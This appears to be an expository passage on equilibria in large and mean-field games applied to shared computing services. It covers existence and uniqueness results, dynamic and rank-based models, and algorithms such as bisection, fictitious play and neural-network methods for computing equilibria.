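Let B(x) be the set of loads that could result if every user made a best response to a load of x. It can contain more than one load because some users may be indifferent. An equilibrium is a load x that belongs to B(x). *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) proves existence with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium if B(x) is never empty, B(x) has no gaps, and the graph of B is closed. B(x) has no gaps because indifferent users can divide in any proportion. The graph is closed because payoffs are continuous, so if joining is at least as good as staying out at every load in a convergent sequence, it is also at least as good at the limit.

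Suppose every user has a job worth 0.5, access is free and c = 1. All users join if the load is below 0.5, and none join if it is above. At exactly 0.5 they are all indifferent, so B(0.5) contains every load from 0 to 1. Since that includes 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which half of these identical users join.

If joining instead gains each user 1 when the load x is at most 1/2 and loses them 1 otherwise, as might happen if every request timed out above a certain load, there is no equilibrium. Everyone joins if x is at most 1/2, which makes the load 1, and nobody joins if x is above 1/2, which makes the load 0. The resulting load never equals x. The graph of B is not closed, because nobody joins at loads just above 1/2 but everybody does at 1/2. Randomising doesn't create an equilibrium, since no user is ever indifferent.

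A version with 100 users does have equilibria. If exactly 50 join, each of them gains 1, and anyone else who joined would raise the load to 0.51 and lose 1. In a continuum, one more user does not change the load, so this difference disappears. Khan and colleagues object more generally that taking the limit in the usual way can erase differences that matter to players in every finite version of a game. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if mixed strategies need only be *finitely additive*. This weaker notion of probability allows a player to put all the weight "just above 1/2" without putting any on a particular number. The theorem allows any set of players, but they have not yet fully worked out how it relates to models with a continuum of players.

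A simpler repair is to smooth the jump. Suppose the payoff from joining falls linearly from 1 to −1 as the load x rises from 1/2 − δ to 1/2 + δ, so that it equals (1/2 − x)/δ in between. At x = 1/2 all users are indifferent and half can join, so 1/2 is an equilibrium however small δ is, and it is the only one.

Smoothing gives the right load here but not necessarily the right payoffs. Everyone gains zero in the smoothed model, while the 50 joiners in the 100-user game gain 1 each. The smoothed model resembles a different equilibrium of that game, in which each user joins with probability 1/2. A joiner then gains if at most 49 of the 99 others join, which happens with probability exactly 1/2, so the expected gain is zero. The payoffs to expect depend on whether users can settle who joins, for example through reservations.

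### When small requests go first

Population size can also produce a sharp threshold. *A Resource Allocation Game and its Equilibrium Strategies* (Lee, 2026) studies a provider that grants the smallest requests first, each in full or not at all. Each of n players needs an amount v, drawn independently from a known distribution, and requests an amount x. A successful request is worth the smaller of x and v. Players may also bear a request cost ψ(x), even if the provider refuses. Asking for more than v is pointless, but asking for less improves the chance of success.

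A request succeeds if the smaller requests leave enough capacity for it. With few players, this depends on chance. As the number of players n grows, the law of large numbers makes the average amount taken by smaller requests almost certain, so capacity runs out at a predictable request size. The success probability therefore approaches a step function, where requests below that size succeed and larger ones fail.

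Suppose that demands are uniform on [0,1], capacity is 0.375 per player and requests are free. If everyone asked for what they needed, requests up to size y would use y²/2 per player. Capacity would run out at y ≈ 0.87, and the 13 per cent of players who need more would get nothing. Those players would do better to ask for slightly less than 0.87. But then capacity would run out sooner, and more players would have to cut their requests. This stops only at a cap ξ low enough for the provider to serve everyone, which satisfies

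∫₀^ξ v f(v) dv + ξ(1 − F(ξ)) = capacity per player.

For uniform demands, the left side is ξ − ξ²/2, which equals 0.375 at ξ = 0.5. Half the players then get all they need, and the rest get 0.5 each. If the marginal cost of requesting reaches 1 at a request below ξ, players request only that amount, and some capacity stays idle.

In this example, players use 0.375 per head with or without capping, but capping changes who gets the capacity. A player who needs 0.9 gets 0.5 instead of nothing, and one who needs 0.8 gets 0.5 instead of 0.8.

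Lee's limit formula sets the success probability to zero at exactly the cap, where half the players in this example are. It should be one there, because capacity just covers all the capped requests. Otherwise the cap would not be stable, as Lee's two-player version shows. With a capacity of 2 and exponentially distributed demands with means of 1 and 1/2, Lee allows both players to cap their requests at any common level between 1 and about 1.17. But only the cap of 1 is an equilibrium in the usual sense, because above 1 the provider cannot serve two capped players, and either could gain by asking for slightly less than the other.

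The step function ignores random variation in total demand. Lee's refinement treats the amount taken by smaller requests as normally distributed, with a standard deviation proportional to √n. The success probability is then a smooth curve Φ(w), where Φ is the standard normal CDF and w is the expected capacity left after this request and all smaller ones, divided by that standard deviation. A player chooses the request x between 0 and v with the highest expected payoff, xΦ(w) − ψ(x).

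At first this payoff rises with x, so players with small demands ask for all they need. Suppose that it peaks at a request of τ. In Lee's account, two simple rules for players who need more than τ may both fail: asking for everything is too aggressive, because the payoff drops below its peak, and stopping at τ is too cautious. Lee then has requests η(v) rise with demand at just the rate that keeps

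η(v)Φ(w) − ψ(η(v))

at its peak value. A larger request brings more if it succeeds, and the lower chance of success exactly cancels the gain. Lee calls this the *chattering regime*, after a term in control theory, because a strategy that switches rapidly between rising one for one with demand and not rising at all approximates it.

In one example, 100 players have exponential demands with a mean of 1 and no request costs. With a capacity of 120, players with demands up to 17.3 request the full amount, which covers almost everyone. With a capacity of 100, the payoff peaks at a request of 3.53, and the 3 per cent of players who need more enter the chattering regime. The first-order limit does not capture this, because its cap is infinite when capacity equals average demand.

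But the chattering strategy in this example is not an equilibrium. By Lee's formulas, a request of 3.53 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and yields 3.22 on average. A player who needs 4 would have to request about 4.3 to keep the same payoff, and the excess is worthless to them. Players could still reasonably spread out their requests and avoid ties by balancing size against risk, as identical bidders did in the queue. This spread probably has to begin at a request smaller than τ. Lee's algorithm cannot detect this because it settles small requests without taking larger ones into account.

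### When the equilibrium is unique

In the congested service, the load x solves x = 1 − F(p + cx). The left side increases with x and the right side is non-increasing, so the equation has at most one solution. This holds for any distribution of values without atoms and any delay cost that rises with the load.

The general version of this argument is the *monotonicity condition* of Lasry and Lions. Suppose a player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their type and action and a part u(a, m) that depends on the action a and the population's distribution of actions m. The condition is that for any two different distributions m and m′,

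Σₐ [u(a, m) − u(a, m′)] [m(a) − m′(a)] < 0.

On average, actions become less attractive when more players take them. In the congested service, only joiners' payoffs depend on the population, and the sum for loads x and x′ is −c(x − x′)².

Uniqueness follows from comparing two supposed equilibria, much as the previous section compared two bidders. In each equilibrium, players do at least as well on average with the actions they take there as they would with the actions they take in the other. Adding these two inequalities cancels the parts that depend on types and leaves the sum above, which must be at least zero. That contradicts the condition unless the two distributions are the same.

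Milchtaich obtains a similar result without splitting the payoff in two. In a *crowding game*, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others choose the same one, and falls as that number rises. Players can differ in how much crowding bothers them for each action. Suppose that users choose among several data centres, and that some centres are busier in equilibrium A than in equilibrium B. Anyone who uses one of these centres in A is worse off than in B, where they could have used the same centre with less crowding. But a user can be worse off in A only if the centre they use in B is busier in A, since otherwise they could use it in A and do at least as well. So everyone at the busier centres in A also uses one of them in B, and the total load on these centres cannot be higher in A. This contradicts the assumption that each of them is busier in A, so the load at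 each centre, and every user's payoff, must be the same in all equilibria.

Different equilibria may still send users to different centres. If two equal groups of users face two identical centres, each centre carries half the load, but either group can fill either centre, or both groups can split. Giving one group a slight preference for the first centre leaves only one equilibrium, in which that group goes to the first centre and the other goes to the second. Milchtaich proves that the equilibrium is *generically* unique, meaning that games with multiple equilibria are exceptional and arbitrarily small changes in payoffs can turn them into games with one. In finite crowding games, multiple equilibria need not be exceptional. For example, three users who each want a machine to themselves can share out three machines in six ways, all of which are equilibria.

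Congestion games, where players share resources such as roads or network links, allow another test of uniqueness. Their equilibria are the distributions that minimise a single function, the *potential*. Lacker and Ramanan note that the equilibrium is unique if the potential is strictly convex. In the congested service, the equilibrium load instead maximises a function, the total value of the jobs that run minus px + cx²/2. For uniform values, its slope is 1 − x − p − cx, which is zero at the equilibrium load. The total delay cost is cx², but the function subtracts only half of it, so maximising the function does not maximise welfare.

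### Services that become more valuable with use

The monotonicity condition fails if users benefit from each other's presence, for example on a platform where they share tools they have built. Let the payoff from joining be v + ax − p, where a measures how much each user gains from the others. Users join if v is at least p − ax. With a = 1.5, p = 1.2 and uniform values, there are three equilibria:

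- At x = 0, a user would need a value of at least 1.2 to join, and nobody has one.
- At x = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.6, and 40 per cent of users have values above it.
- At x = 1, the cut-off is −0.3, so everyone joins.

Payoffs are continuous, so the existence theorems apply, but they do not determine which equilibrium to expect. The middle equilibrium, at a load of 0.4, is unstable. If users expect a load of 0.5, 55 per cent of them join. If they then expect 0.55, 62.5 per cent join, and so on until everyone has joined. An expectation of 0.3 leads to zero in the same way. A load of 0.4 is therefore better understood as a tipping point than as a forecast. No user is worse off at x = 1 than in either of the other equilibria, but a provider that starts with no users may have to subsidise the first ones to get past the tipping point.

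The equilibrium can be unique even with mutual benefit. For uniform values, an increase in the expected load raises the number who want to join by *a* times that increase, so there is only one equilibrium if *a* is below 1. The monotonicity condition guarantees uniqueness, but a unique equilibrium can exist without it.

### Ordering whole distributions

Loads are numbers, so they are easy to compare. If players choose among many levels of use, comparing outcomes requires an order on distributions. A distribution with CDF G′ *first-order stochastically dominates* one with CDF G if G′(b) ≤ G(b) at every b, so at least as many players are above any given level under G′ as under G. A game has *complementarities* if a shift to a dominating distribution makes higher actions more attractive to each player.

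Balbus, Dziewulski and colleagues (2017), in *A qualitative theory of large games with strategic complementarities*, prove that such games have a greatest and a least equilibrium. Payoffs must satisfy single crossing between a player's own action and the distribution, and if an action has several components, more of one must not make the others less attractive. Payoffs must also be continuous in the player's own action, but they may jump as the distribution changes. The direction of a jump matters. If the payoffs in the game without an equilibrium are reversed, so that joining loses 1 at loads up to 1/2 and gains 1 above that, both x = 0 and x = 1 are equilibria.

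The proof also suggests a way to find the two extreme equilibria. All players start at the highest action, then in each round they all switch to their highest best response to the current distribution. Each round can only lower the distribution. If payoffs are continuous along such sequences of distributions, the process converges to the greatest equilibrium, and starting from the lowest action leads to the least. With a = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the loads from the top are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, and those from the bottom are 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on. Both converge to 0.2, and since every equilibrium lies between the two limits, 0.2 is the only one.

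Balbus and colleagues also show that both extreme equilibria rise or stay the same when a change, such as a price cut, makes higher actions more attractive to everyone. In the example with a = 1.5, the least equilibrium is zero at any price of 1 or more and jumps to full use as soon as the price falls below 1. The middle equilibrium, x = 2(p − 1), falls when the price is cut. Cutting the price from 1.2 to 1.1 lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2, because fewer users are now needed to tip the market toward full use.

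In finite games with complementarities, the equilibria often form a *lattice*, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The usual proof requires the space of outcomes to be a lattice too. Distributions on a line form a lattice, since taking the lower of two CDFs at each point gives their least upper bound.

When actions have two components, two distributions may have no least upper bound. Suppose users choose a small or large model and low or high priority. In outcome A, half of them choose the large model with low priority, and in outcome B, half choose the small model with high priority. Everyone else in both outcomes chooses the small model with low priority. Distributions C and D both dominate A and B. In C, half the users choose the large model with high priority and half choose the small model with low priority. In D, half choose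 the large model with low priority and half choose the small model with high priority. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because C has more users who choose the large model with high priority and D has fewer who choose the small model with low priority. No distribution that lies below both C and D still dominates A and B, so A and B have no least upper bound.

Balbus and colleagues therefore use a fixed-point theorem that requires such bounds only for chains of distributions, where each distribution dominates the last. This is enough to show that greatest and least equilibria exist, but the equilibria between them need not form a lattice. If players affect each other only through a single number, such as the load, the analyst can apply the standard lattice argument to that number instead of the distribution.

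## Modelling players whose state changes over time

Players in the models so far act once, but many users of computing services act repeatedly, and what they do today affects what they can do tomorrow. A job that does not run stays in the queue, and a team that spends its budget in the morning cannot bid in the afternoon. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a system in which teams bid for machine-learning chips with credits. In every market cycle, the system adds up each team's queued workloads, and an automated bidder computes a bid from the team's balance, income and settings.

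A one-shot model can be repeated every period, but its players still do not look ahead. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (2026) models a GPU cloud whose tenants see a price P and a congestion signal D each period and choose the rate λ at which to submit work. They maximise w log(1 + λ) − (P + δD)λ, where w measures how much they value the work and δ how much delay hurts them. The best rate is w/(P + δD) − 1, or zero if that is negative. The queue carries over from period to period, but a tenant who expects a lower price tonight does not submit less work now. The model's guarantees do not cover tenants who delay their response.

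### A service where jobs can wait

Suppose that new jobs arrive in a quantity of 1/3 each period, each belonging to a different small user. The value v of running a job is uniform on [0,1] and changes every period, because a result may be urgent one day and not the next. Access is free, but when the load is x, delay reduces the payoff of each user who submits a job by x. Waiting carries no direct penalty, but with probability 1/3 the job becomes pointless before the next period. The equilibrium follows in four steps.

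1. **Assume a constant load.** Say it is 1/4 in every period.
2. **Solve one user's problem.** Let W be the expected payoff from an unfinished job before the user learns this period's v. Submitting yields v − 1/4 and waiting yields 2W/3, so W is the average of the larger of the two. An equation of this kind, which defines the value of a state through the value of the states that may follow, is a *dynamic program*. Its solution here is W = 3/8. Waiting is then worth 1/4, so users submit if v is at least 1/2.
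3. **Compute the population that this policy generates.** Half the jobs wait each period, and two thirds of those survive. The stock of jobs m therefore satisfies m = 1/3 + m/3, which gives m = 1/2.
4. **Compare.** Users submit half of this stock, so the load is 1/4, as assumed.

Other guesses fail the last step. If users expected a load of 0.4, they would wait more often and produce a load of only about 0.23.

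Users with values between 1/4 and 1/2 would gain by submitting, but they wait because the job may be worth more later. In a model without foresight, users would submit whenever v exceeded the load. That model would predict a load of 0.29, which is about a sixth too high, and a backlog of 0.41, which is about a sixth too low.

### Stationary and oblivious equilibrium

A policy and a distribution that pass this test form a *stationary equilibrium*, or stationary mean-field equilibrium. Individual players keep changing state, but the share of players in each state stays the same. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) defines this equilibrium for a general game in which each player has a state, chooses an action and discounts future payoffs. In an equilibrium (μ, f), the policy μ is optimal for a player who expects the distribution of states to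 remain f, and f is an *invariant distribution* under μ, meaning that it stays the same from one period to the next when every player follows μ.

The usual alternative is *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which players respond to the current state of every other player. This quickly becomes impossible to compute. If each of 100 other users has between 0 and 10 unfinished jobs, there are about 47 trillion ways to distribute those users across the backlog sizes, and a strategy must specify what to do in each case. Users are also unlikely to keep track of so much. In a stationary equilibrium, a strategy needs only one action for each size of the user's own backlog.

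*Oblivious Equilibrium* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2005) had applied the same idea to markets with a finite number of firms. The firms are "oblivious" because they base their decisions only on their own state and the long-run average state of the industry. The approximation works when the distribution of firms has a *light tail*, meaning that firms large enough to strongly affect others' profits are very rare. It can fail even in a market with many firms if one of them usually dominates.

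Weintraub and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on what a firm could gain by tracking its rivals. In a model of firms that invest in quality, when customers cared little about quality, the bound was below 0.5 per cent of the firm's value with five firms. When customers cared a lot, it was 5 per cent with five firms and fell below 1 per cent only with 400. The bound was sometimes 10 to 20 times the actual gain.

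The light-tail condition in that paper concerns the equilibrium itself, so an analyst can check it only after solving the model. Adlakha and colleagues give conditions on payoffs and state changes that guarantee a stationary equilibrium exists and has a light tail. Roughly, a higher state must bring diminishing returns. For example, if a firm's profit at quality x is proportional to (x + 1)^θ, returns diminish when θ is below 1. With increasing returns, firms may want to grow without limit, and then there may be no invariant distribution. This can happen in industries where firms' costs fall as they gain experience.

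Two further assumptions matter for computing services. Random shocks must be independent across players, which rules out an outage that adds to everyone's backlog at once. Each player must also face the whole population, not just a few neighbours. *Mean Field Equilibria for Competitive Exploration in Resource Sharing Settings* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2018) relaxes the second assumption. Its players, such as drivers choosing neighbourhoods, respond to the actual number of others at their own location and treat only the other locations as a mean field. In equilibrium, the assumed arrival rate and value of moving elsewhere must match those that players' decisions produce. If crowding lowers payoffs, players leave once the number of others passes a threshold that depends on how rich the location currently is.

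### The two equations in continuous time

A stationary model describes the long run, but not the hours after a price cut or the approach of a deadline. Modelling these requires a distribution that changes over time, and the standard tool is a pair of differential equations.

From here on, x is a player's state, such as a backlog, instead of the load. Time t runs from 0 to T, and m(t,x) is the density of players in state x at time t. A player changes the state at a rate a, called the control, while random shocks of size σ also move it:

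dX = a dt + σ dB,

where X is the player's state and B is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. The player pays a²/2 per unit of time for the effort, a running cost f(x,m) that may depend on the population, and a final cost g(x,m) at time T. Let u(t,x) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards for a player in state x. The pair is

−∂u/∂t − (σ²/2) ∂²u/∂x² + ½(∂u/∂x)² = f(x,m), with u(T,x) = g(x,m(T,·)),

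∂m/∂t − (σ²/2) ∂²m/∂x² − ∂(m ∂u/∂x)/∂x = 0, with m(0,x) = m₀(x).

The first equation is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*, the continuous-time form of the dynamic program. The derivative ∂u/∂x is the marginal cost of backlog, and the best control is a = −∂u/∂x. The second is the *Fokker–Planck equation*, also called the forward Kolmogorov equation. It describes how the population density changes from its initial value m₀ as players move at their chosen rates and shocks spread them out. *Conservation laws of mean field games equations* (2023) gives a version for several dimensions and general costs, in which the *Hamiltonian* H replaces ½(∂u/∂x)² − f.

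The first equation runs backward because players know the cost of each final state and work out earlier decisions from it. The second runs forward from the known initial population. *Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control* (Laurière, 2021) explains that a computer cannot solve both in a single pass through time, because each equation depends on the other's solution. *Mean Field Games Incorporating Carryover Effects* (2024), which studies advertising, describes the solution as a prediction that comes true.

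A small case can be solved by hand. Suppose every team starts the day with a backlog of 6 and wants to end it with half the average backlog. Let T = 1, let the final cost be half the squared distance from that target, and let there be no running cost f. If the teams expect a final average of 4, their target is 2, and the backward equation gives

u(t,x) = (x − 2)²/(2(2 − t)) + (σ²/2) ln(2 − t).

The best control is −(x − 2)/(2 − t), which moves an average team halfway from 6 to 2. The forward equation therefore gives a final average of 4, which matches the expectation.

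The teams would be better off if they all worked less. Without shocks, each team's equilibrium cost is 4, with 2 for effort and 2 for missing the target. A planner who minimised the average cost would choose a final backlog of 4.8, which lowers the total to 3.6 per team. The teams work too much because each ignores that reducing its own backlog lowers the average and makes the target harder for everyone else. Laurière notes that the cost is generally higher in equilibrium than under the planner's solution.

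The pair describes only the path that players expect. *The Master Equation in Mean Field Theory* (2014) instead uses a single function U(x,m,t), which gives the value of state x at time t for any population m, including populations off that path. Along the equilibrium path, U equals u.

### Phone apps that bid for service

*A Mean Field Game Approach to Scheduling in Cellular Systems* (Manjrekar, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2013) applies the stationary method to an auction. Phone apps generate data to send, and each base station serves one app at a time. A common rule is to serve the longest queue first, which minimises the expected length of the longest queue. But the base station can't see how much data each phone has waiting, so users could exaggerate to get served sooner. The base station therefore runs a *second-price auction* in every period, in which the highest bidder gets one unit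 of service and pays the second-highest bid.

An app's state is its queue length q, and each period it incurs a cost C(q) that rises ever more steeply with q. New data arrive at random, and with probability 1 − β the user closes the app and starts another with a fresh queue. The app bids as if the bids of its M − 1 competitors were independent draws from a distribution with CDF ρ. Under this assumption, a bid of b wins with probability ρ(b)^(M−1).

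In a second-price auction it is best to bid what winning is worth. Here that is the expected future cost saved by having one unit less in the queue:

b(q) = β E[V(q + A) − V(max(q − 1, 0) + A)],

where A is the amount of new data and V(q) is the lowest expected cost from then on, including payments. Suppose that C(q) = q², β = 0.9 and A averages 1/2. An app that looked only one period ahead would bid 1.8q for any q of at least 1. The equilibrium bid is higher, because a shorter queue also saves costs in later periods.

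In equilibrium, the apps' bids must themselves have the CDF ρ. Manjrekar and colleagues prove that such a ρ exists using Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which extends the kind of argument in the previous section to spaces of functions. The proof requires that a small change in the assumed bid distribution cause only a small change in the resulting one. Ties prevented this in the one-shot queue, but here no single bid has positive probability, because arrivals and fresh queues have smooth distributions and longer queues always bid strictly more. The theorem does not show that the equilibrium is unique.

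If all apps have the same cost function, the auction serves the longest queue in every cell first. This does not require equilibrium, because bids rise with queue length for any shared belief ρ. If delay harms video calls more than email, the auction follows a weighted version of this rule, so a short video-call queue can be served before a long email queue.

In simulations with 100,000 users in 10,000 cells, the bid distribution converged in fewer than 20 rounds of updating. Queues were longer when each cell had more users or when users kept apps open longer.

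The result depends on users moving to a random cell in every period and always being able to pay their bids. Because users move randomly, an app almost never meets a rival whose queue it has already influenced. People who stay in the same office all day would meet the same rivals repeatedly and could learn from past auctions. In a credit system like that of *Quota Marketplace*, a team's credit balance would be a second state, and a team with a long queue but few credits could lose to a richer team with a short queue.

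### Rewards that depend on rank

In some dynamic games, the reward depends on a player's final position relative to the others. *A rank-based mean field game in the strong formulation* (Bayraktar and Zhang, 2016) studies players who start at zero and make progress until a deadline T. Progress follows dX = a dt + σ dB, as before, and effort a reduces a player's payoff by ka² per unit of time. A player who finishes at x receives R(x, F(x)), where F is the CDF of final progress, so the reward depends on both absolute performance x and rank F(x).

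For a given F, let V(t,x) now be the highest expected payoff from time t on. The backward equation is

∂V/∂t + (σ²/2) ∂²V/∂x² + (∂V/∂x)²/(4k) = 0, with V(T,x) = R(x, F(x)),

and the best effort is (∂V/∂x)/(2k). Writing V as 2kσ² times the logarithm of a new function turns this into the heat equation, which has a known solution. Effort fades when a player is very far ahead or very far behind.

If only rank matters and R = F(x), the equilibrium can be written down. With λ = 1/(2kσ²) and Φ the standard normal CDF,

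(1 − e^(−λF(x)))/(1 − e^(−λ)) = Φ(x/(σ√T)).

For σ = T = 1 and k = 0.36, the median player finishes at about 0.43, compared with 0 if nobody made an effort. The average rank is 1/2 in both cases, so effort only lowers each player's expected net payoff, from 0.5 to about 0.44. The contest's organiser may still value the extra progress.

General results are harder to prove because F can jump. When it does, a tiny change in where the others finish can change a player's rank abruptly, as in the bidding queue. Rank therefore violates the *Lipschitz* condition that many proofs need, under which the reward changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution. Bayraktar, Cvitanić and Zhang (2018), in *Large tournament games*, also point out that F depends on the equilibrium, so one cannot assume in advance that it is smooth.

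In Bayraktar and Zhang's model, random shocks to players' progress solve this problem. Before the deadline, a player's expected reward averages R over many possible finishing points, and the points where F jumps have no weight in this average. The averaging weakens as the deadline approaches, but total effort stays bounded. It also helps that rank affects only the final reward, not how a player's progress evolves. Bayraktar and Zhang prove that an equilibrium exists and is unique under a monotonicity condition like that of Lasry and Lions. If rewards depend only on rank, the model can also include a shock common to all players, because it moves everyone by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

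Bayraktar and colleagues model tournaments that rank players by how soon they finish a task. Total welfare can rise when effort becomes more burdensome, because players then waste less of it on overtaking each other. If the total prize grows with the share of players who finish, the game can have several equilibria.

### Replacing the distribution with one quantile

Many contests only separate winners from losers. If a provider offers reserved capacity to the top 5 per cent of applicants, an applicant only has to beat the score that 95 per cent of the population do not exceed. This is the 0.95-quantile, the point where F reaches 0.95. *Ranking Quantilized Mean-Field Games with an Application to Early-Stage Venture Investments* (Foguen Tchuendom, Firoozi and Breton, 2025) uses such a quantile to model start-ups competing for a further round of funding, where q is the α-quantile of their final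 market values.

The usual method is to fix q, solve one player's problem, compute the resulting quantile and require it to equal q. The difficulty depends on the penalty for missing q. In the *target* version, a player who finishes at x is penalized in proportion to (x − q)², whether x is below or above q. The best effort is then linear in the player's state, so a population that starts normally distributed stays normally distributed. Its quantile is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, about 1.64 for the 0.95-quantile. The equilibrium is unique and can be found by solving ordinary differential equations.

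If N players use this solution, none can gain more than order 1/√N by deviating. The error is larger for extreme quantiles, because few players finish near them and their positions in a finite sample are less certain. In the paper's formula, the factor that multiplies 1/√N is about three times as large for the top 1 per cent as for the top half, so the same accuracy requires about nine times as many players.

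In the target version, players who are ahead of the target oddly try to fall back to it. In the more natural *threshold* version, only players who finish below q incur the penalty, and players stop making an effort once they are certain to succeed. The distribution is then no longer normal, and its quantile can respond irregularly to small changes in behaviour. Foguen Tchuendom and colleagues solve this version numerically and find results close to the target version's in all the cases they try, including one with 1,000 start-ups competing for the top 5 per cent. They have not proved that the threshold version has a unique equilibrium, or that its solution is nearly optimal for a finite number of players.

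## Computing the equilibrium and fitting it to data

Most of the earlier examples can be solved by hand because values are uniformly distributed. For other distributions, or for players who plan ahead, a computer usually has to search for the equilibrium. To apply the model to a real service, an analyst also has to estimate the distribution of values from users' behavior.

### Bisection and repeated guessing

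Let T(x) = 1 − F(p + cx) be the load that results when all users of the congested service expect a load of x. In equilibrium, T(x) = x. For uniform values, p = 0.1 and c = 1.5, T(x) = max(0, 0.9 − 1.5x), and the equilibrium load is 0.36.

*Bisection* finds this load by repeatedly halving an interval. An expected load of 0.5 produces an actual load of 0.15, so the equilibrium is below 0.5. An expected load of 0.25 produces 0.525, so the equilibrium is above 0.25. The next midpoint, 0.375, produces about 0.34, which leaves the interval from 0.25 to 0.375. Twenty steps locate the equilibrium to within a millionth.

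Using each result as the next guess instead fails here. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.15 and 0.675, then alternates between 0 and 0.9 forever. Each round multiplies the error by −1.5, so the guesses overshoot further until they reach the limits of their possible range. With uniform values, the method converges only if c is below 1.

*Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2025) extends bisection to dynamic games in which players affect each other through a single number. For each guess at that number, the algorithm follows the four steps of the previous section's waiting-jobs example, and the final comparison determines which half of the interval to search next. In that example, an expected load of 0.2 produces a load of about 0.256 and an expected load of 0.3 produces about 0.243, so the equilibrium, 0.25, lies between 0.2 and 0.3.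 The method requires the response to be continuous, but it doesn't require the monotonicity condition or a *contraction*, a response that shrinks errors in every round. Because a player's best policy can jump when two actions tie, Light adds a small bonus for randomising, which smooths the jumps and only slightly reduces the player's payoff.

Bisection finds only one equilibrium, even if there are several. The service that becomes more valuable with use had equilibria at 0, 0.4 and 1, and a search that begins at 0.5 ends at 1. Computing T(x) on a fine grid first would reveal all three.

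### Averaging the guesses

*Damping* reduces the overshooting by moving only part of the way to each new result. With equal weight on the old and new loads, the guesses starting from 0.5 are 0.325, 0.369, 0.358 and 0.361. Each round now multiplies the error by −0.25.

The right weight depends on the game. With c = 4, equal weights again multiply the error by −1.5, and the guesses end up alternating between about 0.13 and 0.26, on either side of the equilibrium at 0.18. Light points out that for any fixed weight there are simple games in which damping fails.

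*Fictitious play* avoids having to choose a fixed weight. Players respond to the average of all loads so far, so the newest load gets a weight of 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. With c = 4, the average goes from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.167, 0.183 and then 0.18.

*Mirror descent* instead gives each action a running score, the total payoff it would have earned so far, and players choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with the scores. In the congested service, the score for joining after n rounds is n(v − p − cx̄), where x̄ is the average of the past loads. Users therefore respond to the same average as in fictitious play, but more gradually, and those closest to indifference randomise for longest. Suppose c is 1.5 again, everyone starts by joining with probability 1/2, and the odds of joining are e raised to the score. The load is then 0.5, 0.415, 0.370 and 0.350 in the first four rounds,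 and eventually settles at 0.36.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, list both methods among those known to work for games with a fixed number of periods. The proofs they cite are for continuous-time versions and require monotone payoffs and *population-independent transitions*, which means other players may affect a player's payoffs but not how that player's state changes. One-shot games have no states, and monotone payoffs are a broad class. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) gives an example of a monotone game without a potential function, so results for congestion games do not cover all monotone games.

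Some convergence guarantees apply only to the average of the policies from all iterations. This is inconvenient when the policies are large neural networks, which are hard to average. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (2024) proves that the policies themselves can converge, even when the monotonicity condition holds only weakly and there may be several equilibria. Earlier work had shown this for mirror descent only under strict monotonicity.

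Another common remedy is *regularisation*, which rewards players for randomising, often much more strongly than Light's method does. Suppose users join with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(v − p − cx)/λ)), where a larger λ means more randomness. In the example with c = 1.5, setting λ = 0.5 makes repeated guessing converge, but to a load of 0.405 instead of 0.36. Lowering λ to 0.1 brings the equilibrium to 0.361, but repeated guessing again fails to converge. Yardim and colleagues criticise many learning algorithms for stationary equilibria because the algorithms' guarantees require so much regularisation that the answer stays biased however long they run.

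### A network that maps players to strategies

These methods are awkward when every player faces a different aggregate. For example, users of a network of data centres may care mostly about the load near them. For such games, Martin and Sandholm train a neural network that takes a description of a player, such as a location, and returns that player's strategy. Adding random noise to the input allows mixed strategies. A single neural network can represent infinitely many players because it generalises from the players sampled in training to those in between.

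All players share the network's parameters, so an algorithm that adjusted them to raise the average payoff would change everyone's behaviour at once and take into account the delay that users impose on each other. In the congested service with p = 0.1 and c = 1.5, this leads to a load of 0.225, which maximises users' total payoff but is not an equilibrium. Martin and Sandholm therefore copy the network in each round, use the copy for one randomly chosen player and the original for everyone else, and compute how changing only the copy would affect that player's payoff. They then apply the update to the shared network.

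They tested the method on five kinds of game, with eight training runs for each experiment:

- In *Ising games*, named after a model of magnetism, players balance a personal preference against agreement with their neighbours. A second version penalises the distance from each.
- In *Cournot competition*, firms choose how much to produce. In one version they face a common price, and in another the price depends on the output of nearby firms.
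- In a *crowding game*, players look for valuable locations away from other players.

Training took 9 to 14 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip, and the strategies approached equilibrium. In the one-dimensional Ising game, strategies switched sharply between −1 and 1 several times as the player's position changed. Ordinary networks tend to smooth out these switches, so Martin and Sandholm first pass each position through a set of sine waves of different frequencies.

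The results show that the method can work, but there is no general proof that it converges. The method is also unnecessary for the Cournot game with a common price, because that price depends only on total output and bisection would solve the game almost instantly. The network is better suited to the local version, because each firm responds to a different total.

### How hard the general problem is

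No algorithm is likely to solve every mean-field game quickly. Yardim and colleagues prove this for games with finitely many states, even when payoffs and transitions respond continuously to the population. Their results use the class PPAD, introduced earlier for anonymous games.

Computation can be hard even when no player optimises. If the policy is fixed and the chance of moving between states depends on the population, finding a distribution that the policy leaves approximately unchanged is PPAD-complete. The permitted error in each state is ε/S, where S is the number of states and ε is a fixed constant.

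Computing an equilibrium is also hard in general when transitions do not depend on the population. With only two periods, it is PPAD-complete to find a policy from which no player can gain more than ε/S, again for some fixed ε. The payoffs in this result combine the population shares using arithmetic, maxima and minima. If payoffs are linear in the shares, the problem is still PPAD-complete when the required accuracy is part of the input, but this does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of 1/ε.

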